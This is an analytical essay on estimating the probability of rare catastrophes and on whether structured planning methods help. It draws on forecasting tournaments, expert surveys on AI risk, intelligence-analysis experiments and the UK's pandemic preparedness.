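Suppose the city has gone 80 years without a three-week outage. If the chance of one is $p$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance of $n$ quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the largest $p$ that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 80 years, the upper bound is a little under 4% a year, or about 1 in 27. The planner can be fairly confident that the true figure is below that, but many very different figures are:

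| True chance of a long outage each year | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

The years without an outage are some evidence against an annual likelihood of 1 in 30, but they don't rule it out, and they hardly help the planner choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The second trunk main was worth buying if it would prevent at least one outage every 2,000 years. The city would need about 6,000 years without an outage to show that outages are rarer than that.

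The calculation also assumes that the past resembles the present. If the city connected its pumps to a computer network 15 years ago, only those 15 years are evidence about hackers, and the upper bound rises to about 18% a year.

A much longer record is more useful. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000, we would have had only about a one in ten chance of lasting this long. This is reassuring about asteroids, volcanoes and natural dangers that nobody has identified. It offers little reassurance about nuclear weapons, because we have lived with them only since 1945, about as long as the planner's record.

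### Reasons to estimate anyway

The planner can look at other cities. If 1,000 similar cities had each gone 80 years without a three-week outage, that would be 80,000 years of experience, and the upper bound would fall to about 1 in 27,000. But the planner would find some outages. After a winter storm in February 2021, parts of Jackson, Mississippi, had no running water for weeks. The planner has to decide whether Jackson, with its old pipes and shortage of money, is similar enough to count. Forecasters call the chosen group of cases a reference class, and the estimate can depend heavily on which cases it includes.

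Another way is to split the event into steps, as in an event tree. Suppose a gang has a 1 in 20 chance of getting into the company's network in a given year, then a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the pump controls, and then a 1 in 20 chance of doing damage that takes three weeks to repair. Multiplying these gives an annual chance of 1 in 4,000. Other utilities' experience can inform the first figure, a security test the second, and the pump manufacturer's delivery times the third. But if each figure could be up to three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 110,000.

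That range is wide, but it is better than an estimate of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of zero to anything that is logically possible, because no evidence could then change that probability. The news of cancelled army leave multiplied the odds by nine, but if the odds had started at zero, they would have stayed at zero.

Defenders of estimates also argue that planners can't avoid them. A planner who rejects the second trunk main is acting as if it would prevent fewer than one long outage every 2,000 years. If the planner writes that figure down, an engineer who thinks corrosion alone would cause more outages than that can object. I find this argument persuasive, although a budget doesn't reveal exactly what a planner believes. A city that would pay extra to avoid ruin might reasonably buy the main even if it expected only one outage every 5,000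 years.

### Reasons to distrust the estimate

People get better at forecasting partly by finding out when they were wrong. The Canadian intelligence analysts found out within about a year, but someone who gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance each year may wait centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes the same problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody can score those forecasts until AGI arrives, and a good record on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. The report cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when such AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions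 that had failed.

Estimates also depend on the model behind them. Some models of AGI's arrival start from the computing power of the human brain, and estimates of that differ by factors of ten or more, so the date depends largely on which estimate the modeller picks. When a calculated probability is very small, a possible mistake in the calculation can add more risk than the calculation itself found. Suppose engineers calculate the yearly chance of a disaster as 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they left out something important and the true figure is 1 in 100. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance, ten times the figure the engineers calculated.

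A forecast can also change the outcome, as with Brown and Cox's attacker who reads the experts' ranking. Sarma and colleagues think this can happen with technology too. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and became a target that chip companies felt they had to meet. Optimistic forecasts about AI may attract money and researchers, which would speed up its development.

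Some planners give a range instead of a single probability. But the climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) points out that they then need credible upper and lower limits, including for the worst case. Without such limits, she suggests, they may only be able to sort future events into possible and impossible.

### Planning for what is possible

The American sociologist Lee Clarke made the best-known case for planning this way in *Worst Cases* (2005). He disputes the idea that worrying about unlikely disasters is irrational. He contrasts "probabilistic" thinking, which means asking how likely a nuclear plant is to melt down, with "possibilistic" thinking, which means asking what would happen if it did. Planners who start from consequences, like the Idaho engineers, already ask the second question.

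The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) argues in *Worst-Case Thinking* that such thinking is dangerous because it replaces risk assessment with speculation and can push people into acting before they have evidence. A government that imagines its neighbour is about to attack may attack first. Worst-case thinking can also be used to justify spending on almost any fear. All 66 combinations in the water planner's grid are possible, so the planner can't decide which to pay for on possibility alone.

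Clarke replies that he wants to balance probabilistic thinking, not abolish it. His later paper *Possibilistic thinking* says planners should concentrate on consequences without ignoring likelihood, and proposes ways to make such thinking more disciplined. This position is more reasonable than the one Schneier attacks, but in taking it Clarke gives up the claim that planners can do without likelihoods.

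Putting a probability on every fear doesn't solve Schneier's problem either, if the imagined loss is large enough. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts the future lives that human extinction would prevent. A population of ten billion lasting another 1.6 million years would live $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ years in total. On that basis, a programme that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected 16,000 years of life. Nobody can measure a change that small, so anyone seeking funding could claim to have made one without being proved wrong.

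### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tested whether debate could lead skilled people to agree on such probabilities. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it recruited experts on dangers such as nuclear war and AI, along with "superforecasters", who had predicted short-term events unusually well. The 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

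Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, a blog post on the results, reports that the experts and superforecasters were supposed to converge but mostly didn't. After months of debate, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. A planner deciding how much to spend on AI risk would therefore get an estimate about eight times as high from the experts as from the superforecasters.

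The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

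The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are not enough reason for planners to believe them about AI risk. Over all 38 questions, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. The experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

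People who did well on the short-term questions also had no consistent view of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so planners can't settle the argument by following whoever has been right so far. At least for the short-term questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A simple rule that nothing would change would miss every unprecedented catastrophe, but individual forecasters failed to beat it, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

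### What 272 experts think about AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to put numbers on AI catastrophes. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries were surveyed about 24 kinds of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts judged severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

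They did this twice, once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
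| People using AI for weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new safeguards, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%.

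These figures are alarming, but they use a broad definition of "catastrophic", which covers more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or another equally grave harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold, since it did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The persuasion tournament used a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts from tournaments of that kind were between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definitions must explain some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

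Planners also should not combine the risks into one overall chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the risks are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the combined chance. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but it assumes the risks are independent. Some categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows.

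The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It does not show how far such experts as a group might be from the truth. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part, and Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

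If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, we still won't know much about who was right. That outcome has a 78.5% chance if the panel's 21.5% is correct and a 99% chance if a sceptic's 1% is correct, so five quiet years would favour the sceptic by odds of only about 1.26 to 1. For now, the survey is better evidence of which risks experts think deserve attention than of how likely any of them is.

### Can scenarios replace probabilities?

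Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates for planning. They argue that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and that planners for AI should likewise choose plausible, consequential and demanding scenarios and prepare responses to them. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

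Planners have good reasons to distrust a single forecast date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year in which machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

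But calling a scenario "plausible" is a judgement about its likelihood. Planners have to leave some scenarios out, as British officials do by setting a minimum likelihood for their risk register. Sarma and colleagues also recognise that the severe consequences of being unprepared could justify almost any amount of precaution, and that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. They therefore favour investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and better ways to test AI systems.

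This helps with what to buy, but less with how much to spend or how soon. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then. Suppose a government can either train specialists over six years or pay more for a smaller team that can start next month. If AGI arrives in three years, only the smaller team will help. The government can't divide its money sensibly between the two without some view of how likely AGI is to arrive that soon.

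The view can be rough, though. The planner choosing between tankers and protection for the pumps only had to decide whether hackers would cause more than 71% of long outages. The same approach works with the estimate of 1 in 150 to 1 in 110,000 for a hacker causing a three-week outage. Suppose that outage would cost the city £600 million, and that each of these measures would prevent it completely:

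| Measure | Cost per year | Worth buying if the yearly chance is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise running the pumps by hand | £4,000 | 1 in 150,000 | Buy |
| Keep spare pump controllers in store | £150,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Unclear |
| Build and staff a second control centre | £6 million | 1 in 100 | Don't buy |

Across the whole range, the practice sessions are worth their cost and the second control centre isn't, at least as protection against this one event. The planner needs a better estimate only to decide on the spare controllers, and a security test of the pump network might narrow the range enough to do that. If it doesn't, the city's elected leaders will have to decide how much extra they would pay to avoid three weeks without water.

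## Do structured methods find what planners would otherwise miss?

Even a rough estimate of likelihood requires someone to have thought of the event. Supporters of structured methods say these methods make planners think of more events, and often that they also improve probability estimates and decisions. A method could easily help planners think of more events without improving their estimates or decisions. The water planner might list a regional chlorine shortage for the first time, badly overestimate how likely it is, and then buy the wrong thing.

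### The car that wouldn't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what is missing from a list. They showed volunteers a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, and a final branch for "all other problems". The volunteers estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with three branches removed. They should have counted failures from those three causes under "all other problems".

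| Cause | Average estimate, full tree | Average estimate, shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism | 39% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

With the shortened tree, "all other problems" should have received about 47% (39 + 8), but it received 14%. People assigned most of the missing share to the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, giving "all other problems" about 22% when it should have had about 44%.

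This supports structured methods, because people took the three causes seriously when the tree listed them. But even mechanics thought a tidy diagram with large gaps was nearly complete. Similarly, the water planner's grid had no value for contaminated water, and councillors who saw only the grid might not have noticed. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to put a probability on a row called "other", but given this result, analysts will probably make it too small.

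Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Splitting a category can evidently shift people's judgements, just as the water planner's averages shifted when one hacker scenario became six.

One way to look for gaps is to have two groups list causes separately. Suppose one group lists 20 ways to lose the city's water, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's causes. If it also found half of all the causes there are, the total is about 30:

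$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The two lists contain 25 different causes, and the overlap between them implies that both miss about five more. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same causes, as two groups of pump engineers probably would.

### Do procedures produce longer lists?

People leave things out when they work without help. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney reported in 2008 that people who listed their own objectives for a decision omitted nearly half of those they later picked from a longer list as relevant. The participants rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed themselves. A planner who lists the losses a city could not accept is doing a similar task, although the study was about objectives rather than threats.

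American intelligence agencies have spent heavily on "structured analytic techniques", which include brainstorming by fixed rules, checking assumptions, writing alternative scenarios and listing indicators. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reviewed 63 intelligence papers for RAND. About 18 visibly used at least one technique, and these generally covered a wider range of outcomes. The papers that showed no such technique tended to be based on the assumption that current trends would continue.

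This is encouraging, but only weak evidence that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts or their managers chose when to use them, and may have picked questions that already seemed open. About ten of the 18 papers contained alternative scenarios, so they covered more outcomes almost by definition. Artner and colleagues describe the review as a pilot. They did not measure accuracy, and they thought many of the other papers were very good.

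Language models can lengthen planners' lists with little effort. It is less clear whether they fill the gaps, because people using the same model may get similar ideas. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with its help as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. Newer models may produce more varied ideas, and the finding may not carry over to risk assessment. Still, two planning groups that consult the same model should not treat overlap between their lists as a sign that little is missing.

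### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in a 2007 article that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Management books and training courses have repeated the figure since.

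Klein attributed it to experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. Researchers usually summarise those experiments as being about how people explain events. People who treated an outcome as certain gave longer explanations, with more concrete steps, than people who treated it as possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less.

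That result is useful to anyone trying to get a quiet engineer to speak up. But it gives little support to the word "correctly", because an imaginary event has no true cause to check an explanation against. Planners should treat the 30% as unconfirmed, and not as a 30% gain in finding real dangers.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010 by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using a premortem or one of several other methods, such as an ordinary critique. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That is an improvement if the plan is bad, but a method that made people doubt every plan equally would also lower confidence.

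### Why detail can make forecasts worse

Suppose the water planner estimates a 10% chance of a three-week outage in the next 50 years. The planner then considers five possible causes and gives each a 4% chance, for a total of about 20%. The estimate has doubled even though the planner has learned nothing new about the city.

Psychologists call this effect of breaking an event into parts "unpacking". It isn't obvious which figure is better. The fault-tree experiment suggests that 10% may be too low because the planner forgot some causes, but 20% may be too high because any cause seems more likely once described.

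The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared such estimates with what happened. In experiments he described in a 2005 book, he asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, their probabilities for the possible Canadian futures added up to 158% on average, although only one of those futures could happen. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that did not occur.

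The exercise did most harm to the forecasts of "foxes" who specialised in the country concerned. Foxes are Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas, and they usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

A planner whose probabilities add up to 158% can divide each by 1.58, which turns 30% into 19%. This works if the exercise inflated every probability by the same proportion. If it inflated the most vivid scenario's probability more than the others, that probability will still be too high after the correction.

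Two countries are also a small sample. Canada stayed together, so anyone who dismissed its break-up did well. But Quebec rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in the 1995 referendum. If slightly more people had voted yes, Tetlock's imaginative experts might have done better.

Defenders of scenarios also say that Tetlock judged scenarios on a task they weren't meant for. Artner and colleagues cite Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two authorities on structured techniques, who say that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several possible futures rather than predict one. That defence is fair unless someone asks how likely each future is, as budget officials usually do.

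### Scenario training that did help

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a more favourable result from a much larger experiment, on which Tetlock also worked. In the first year, 1,593 people forecast political events through online surveys. The researchers randomly assigned each person either no training or about 45 minutes of training in scenarios or probability. The scenario group learned to imagine more futures and draw decision trees. The probability group learned to start from similar past cases, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

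In the researchers' version of the Brier score, someone who always answers 50% to a yes-or-no question gets 0.5 instead of 0.25, and lower is still better. These are the scores of people who worked alone:

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across the whole experiment, scenario training improved scores, but probability training improved them more. Working in a team also helped more than scenario training did. In the middle weeks, untrained people in teams scored 0.33, while people with scenario training who worked alone scored 0.40 (lower is better).

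The scenario course included warnings against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, both errors that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had made. These warnings may have helped more than imagining scenarios did, but Mellers and colleagues taught both together, so their experiment can't separate the effects. The questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy by the end of 2011. As with the Canadian analysts' forecasts, the results may not apply to rare disasters.

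### Testing Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for what they already believe.

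Early tests gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two controlled experiments with military intelligence analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing greatly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced bias only among people who had no background in intelligence work.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a more careful test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They gave half the analysts, chosen at random, a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using twelve facts about him and the size of each tribe. The right answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

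Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points, so ACH could still make analysts much more or much less accurate.

The analysts' notes show that those who used ACH considered more of the evidence. Twenty of them considered which facts best separated the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained analysts. But only five of the ACH users followed the method's central rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid, while none of the 16 untrained analysts whom the researchers could check did that.

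ACH also gives no guidance on how common each explanation is to begin with. Three of the ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the others. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda 5%, a ratio of six to one. After all twelve facts, their probabilities were 46% and 8%, almost the same ratio. The facts therefore fitted both tribes about equally well, so an analyst who ignored their sizes had no good reason to prefer the Conda. The water planner could make a similar mistake with a sudden loss of pressure, which fits sabotage as well as it fits a burst pipe, even though burst pipes are far more common.

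*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The ACH users' probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Correcting everyone's figures to obey the rules of probability, and then averaging several analysts' figures, helped much more than using ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) again found no advantage for ACH, in an experiment with 227 people and less reliable evidence.

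These are poor results for a method that agencies teach as a cure for bias. They are weaker evidence on whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, because Dhami and colleagues supplied all four tribes as hypotheses. They also mention small studies of 27 junior engineers, in which people using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using two other techniques.

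Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that analysts would judge the future better if they combined structured techniques more closely with forecasting methods. Mandel and colleagues' results suggest one sensible way to do this, which is to use a grid to list the possibilities and a statistical procedure to correct the probabilities.

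### From a longer list to a better decision

None of these experiments tracked how a plan performed in a real emergency, so the case that structured methods improve preparedness has to rest partly on reasoning, including about which mistake is worse. Planners who overestimate a scenario's probability may waste money, but if they miss the scenario altogether, they may overlook a cheap defence against it.

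Suppose the true chance that a hacker causes a three-week outage costing £600 million is 1 in 5,000 a year. Preventing that outage is then worth £120,000 a year. If the planner's grid had left out hackers, the city would not have spent £4,000 a year on practising running the pumps by hand, and would have missed a net benefit of £116,000 a year.

Now suppose the grid includes hackers, but the planner inflates their probability by the same factor as Tetlock's experts, to about 1 in 3,200. Considered on their own, spare pump controllers look worth buying at £150,000 a year, because the planner values them at about £190,000. They are worth £120,000, so the city wastes £30,000 a year by buying them. The inflated figure doesn't change the decisions on the practice sessions or the second control centre.

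On these numbers, the loss from leaving the hacker out is almost four times the loss from exaggerating the danger. But a procedure that produces dozens of scenarios gives the planner as many chances to exaggerate, and four mistakes of that size would cancel out the gain from including the hacker. The planner should therefore add scenarios to the list readily but be much more selective about which ones to spend money on.

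A longer list is also no help if managers reject what is on it, as they did at Fukushima.

A city could test the methods at modest cost by randomly assigning its planning staff to two teams, each with the same budget and two days to plan, and giving only one team a grid or an STPA checklist. An engineer from another utility could then simulate several failures that neither team had seen and record how long homes went without water under each plan.

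## What happened when Covid-19 and Hurricane Katrina tested the plans

The British government ranked a pandemic as its most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, and American officials rehearsed for the flooding of New Orleans thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina. Public inquiries have examined both failures in detail, so they are good cases for studying whether governments prepare for the catastrophes they identify.

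### How a danger gets onto the British register

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's classified list of the most serious dangers to the country. The National Risk Register is its public version.

A government department is responsible for each risk, such as the health department for pandemics. The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario with help from scientists, intelligence staff and companies, then estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Under the 2019 rules, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, officials scored each kind of harm, including deaths, evacuations, economic cost and public outrage, from 0 to 5. Expert groups reviewed the risks that affected the most departments. Panels with independent chairs still do this, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

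A risk's place on the grid was meant to determine how planners would prepare for it. The highest risks would probably get their own plans, and general planning for common consequences would cover many of the others.

The 2019 rules deliberately kept the list short. An accident or natural hazard needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could be included without a probability estimate if there was credible evidence of intent, capability and a weakness to exploit. Officials also left out any scenario whose impact resembled that of a more likely one, a rule that mattered a good deal when Covid-19 came.

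### Two years, five or twenty

Published accounts disagree about how far ahead the assessment looks, mainly because the government has changed the period several times:

| Assessment | Period |
|---|---|
| National Risk Assessment, for emergencies at home, up to 2016 | Five years |
| NSRA, for wider security risks, 2010 to 2017 | Twenty years |
| Combined NSRA, 2019 | Two years |
| NSRA since 2022 | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for attacks |

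The phrase "two to five years", which the Cabinet Office used in July 2026, covers both current periods. The UK government uses the shorter one for attacks because malicious threats can change much faster.

The minimum likelihood changed less than it seems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* gives the floor in 2014 and 2016 as 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is about 1 in 100,000 a year. (The 2019 rules also express 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million, and in one place apply it to "one to two years" instead of one.)

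This floor can't explain why the government had no plan for a coronavirus pandemic. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or 3,000 times the floor, because there had been three in the twentieth century. A coronavirus pandemic was presumably less likely, although two new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002. Even if it had been a hundred times less likely, its probability would still have been 30 times the floor.

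### The wrong disease

The 2019 assessment had two scenarios for new human diseases:

| | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures | Left out | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

By the middle of 2023, about 227,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates. The influenza scenario was therefore large enough. Its main fault was describing a disease that spread without any attempt to stop it. Planners took the illness and deaths as given, and prepared to treat the sick and manage the bodies. Only the small scenario included contact tracing, so nobody had worked out how to trace the contacts of thousands of new patients a day.

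The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said in her statement on the *Module 1 Report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." It had prepared for influenza, which was a reasonable choice. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is.

Several departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was so unlikely as to be a black swan. The Inquiry disagreed, because the outbreaks of SARS in 2002–3 and later of MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. The World Health Organization's list of research priorities from February 2018 supports the Inquiry's view, since it included SARS, MERS and an unknown "Disease X".

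### Too few scenarios

Even a sensible choice of scenario can turn out wrong, which is the reason for having more than one. A very small morphological grid would have shown the gap:

| | Contained outbreak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | No scenario | Planned for |
| Another disease | Planned for | No scenario |

Covid-19 belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Officials had assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. That would have been reasonable if all pandemics called for the same response, but vaccines and antiviral drugs for influenza were no use against a coronavirus.

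Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Her point has some merit, since three scenarios for each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register would make 285. But she could have asked for extra scenarios only for the few risks that could disrupt the whole country, starting with a pandemic, which had been at the top of the list for years.

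The scenarios also left out the harm the response might do. British output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and officials had never assessed the risks of imposing one. Hallett's team found that the assessment looked at emergencies one at a time and largely missed how one could set off another.

A single scenario also caused trouble during the Covid-19 outbreak. Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, thought the government was slow to act partly because it was too concerned with how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Deirdre Hine had raised a similar concern in her 2010 review of the swine flu response, that people would read a worst-case scenario as a prediction.

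### Exercises that changed too little

In February 2016, health officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, using a scenario in which MERS spread in England. Participants raised issues that became urgent in 2020. They worried about protective equipment, and asked for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation and for a system to collect data on patients' contacts.

The three-day Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. It simulated the influenza pandemic the government had chosen to plan for, and concluded that the country's preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The Inquiry heard that Whitehall did not share the lessons with local councils (Peters, in *Lloyd*), although councils would have had to handle many of the consequences.

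By June 2020, the government had completed eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The follow-up work was already two years late in 2019, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, and fell further behind when officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. This meant choosing between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for a no-deal exit, which had a set date.

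Some of the work was useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, and they drew on it for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

In at least one case, the government may have been relying on a plan that didn't exist. Its risk assessments stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it. It saw only interim plans from two health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014. Even so, Hallett (2024) recalls in *Module 1* that many people in 2019 thought the United Kingdom was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

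Fixing any one of these failures would not have been enough. Carrying out every recommendation from Cygnus would have made the country better at caring for the sick but still unable to test and trace on a large scale. Adding a coronavirus pandemic to the assessment might have produced another exercise and another list of unfinished work. Cygnus is the clearest evidence of this, because the government had identified the danger, ranked it first and rehearsed it, but still wasn't ready for it.

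South Korea did better at turning a warning into preparation, but its warning was a real outbreak of MERS, which infected 186 people there in 2015 and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved one for Covid-19 in early February 2020. Planners who want an exercise to lead to similar changes have to persuade people who have not yet been frightened by a real outbreak.

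### Three critiques and what the government did about them

Critics had found fault with the British system before the pandemic. In 2015 the House of Commons Defence Committee called the method flawed because it assumed that anyone could reliably predict which threats would become real (Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’*). In *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, Blagden (2018) thought it useful to weigh a risk's severity against its likelihood, but identified nine limitations that left the exercise flawed. When a House of Lords committee later asked him which mattered most, he began with the fact that the government writes these lists of risks for the public (UK Parliament). A government may not want to publish its view of an ally or admit to a weakness.

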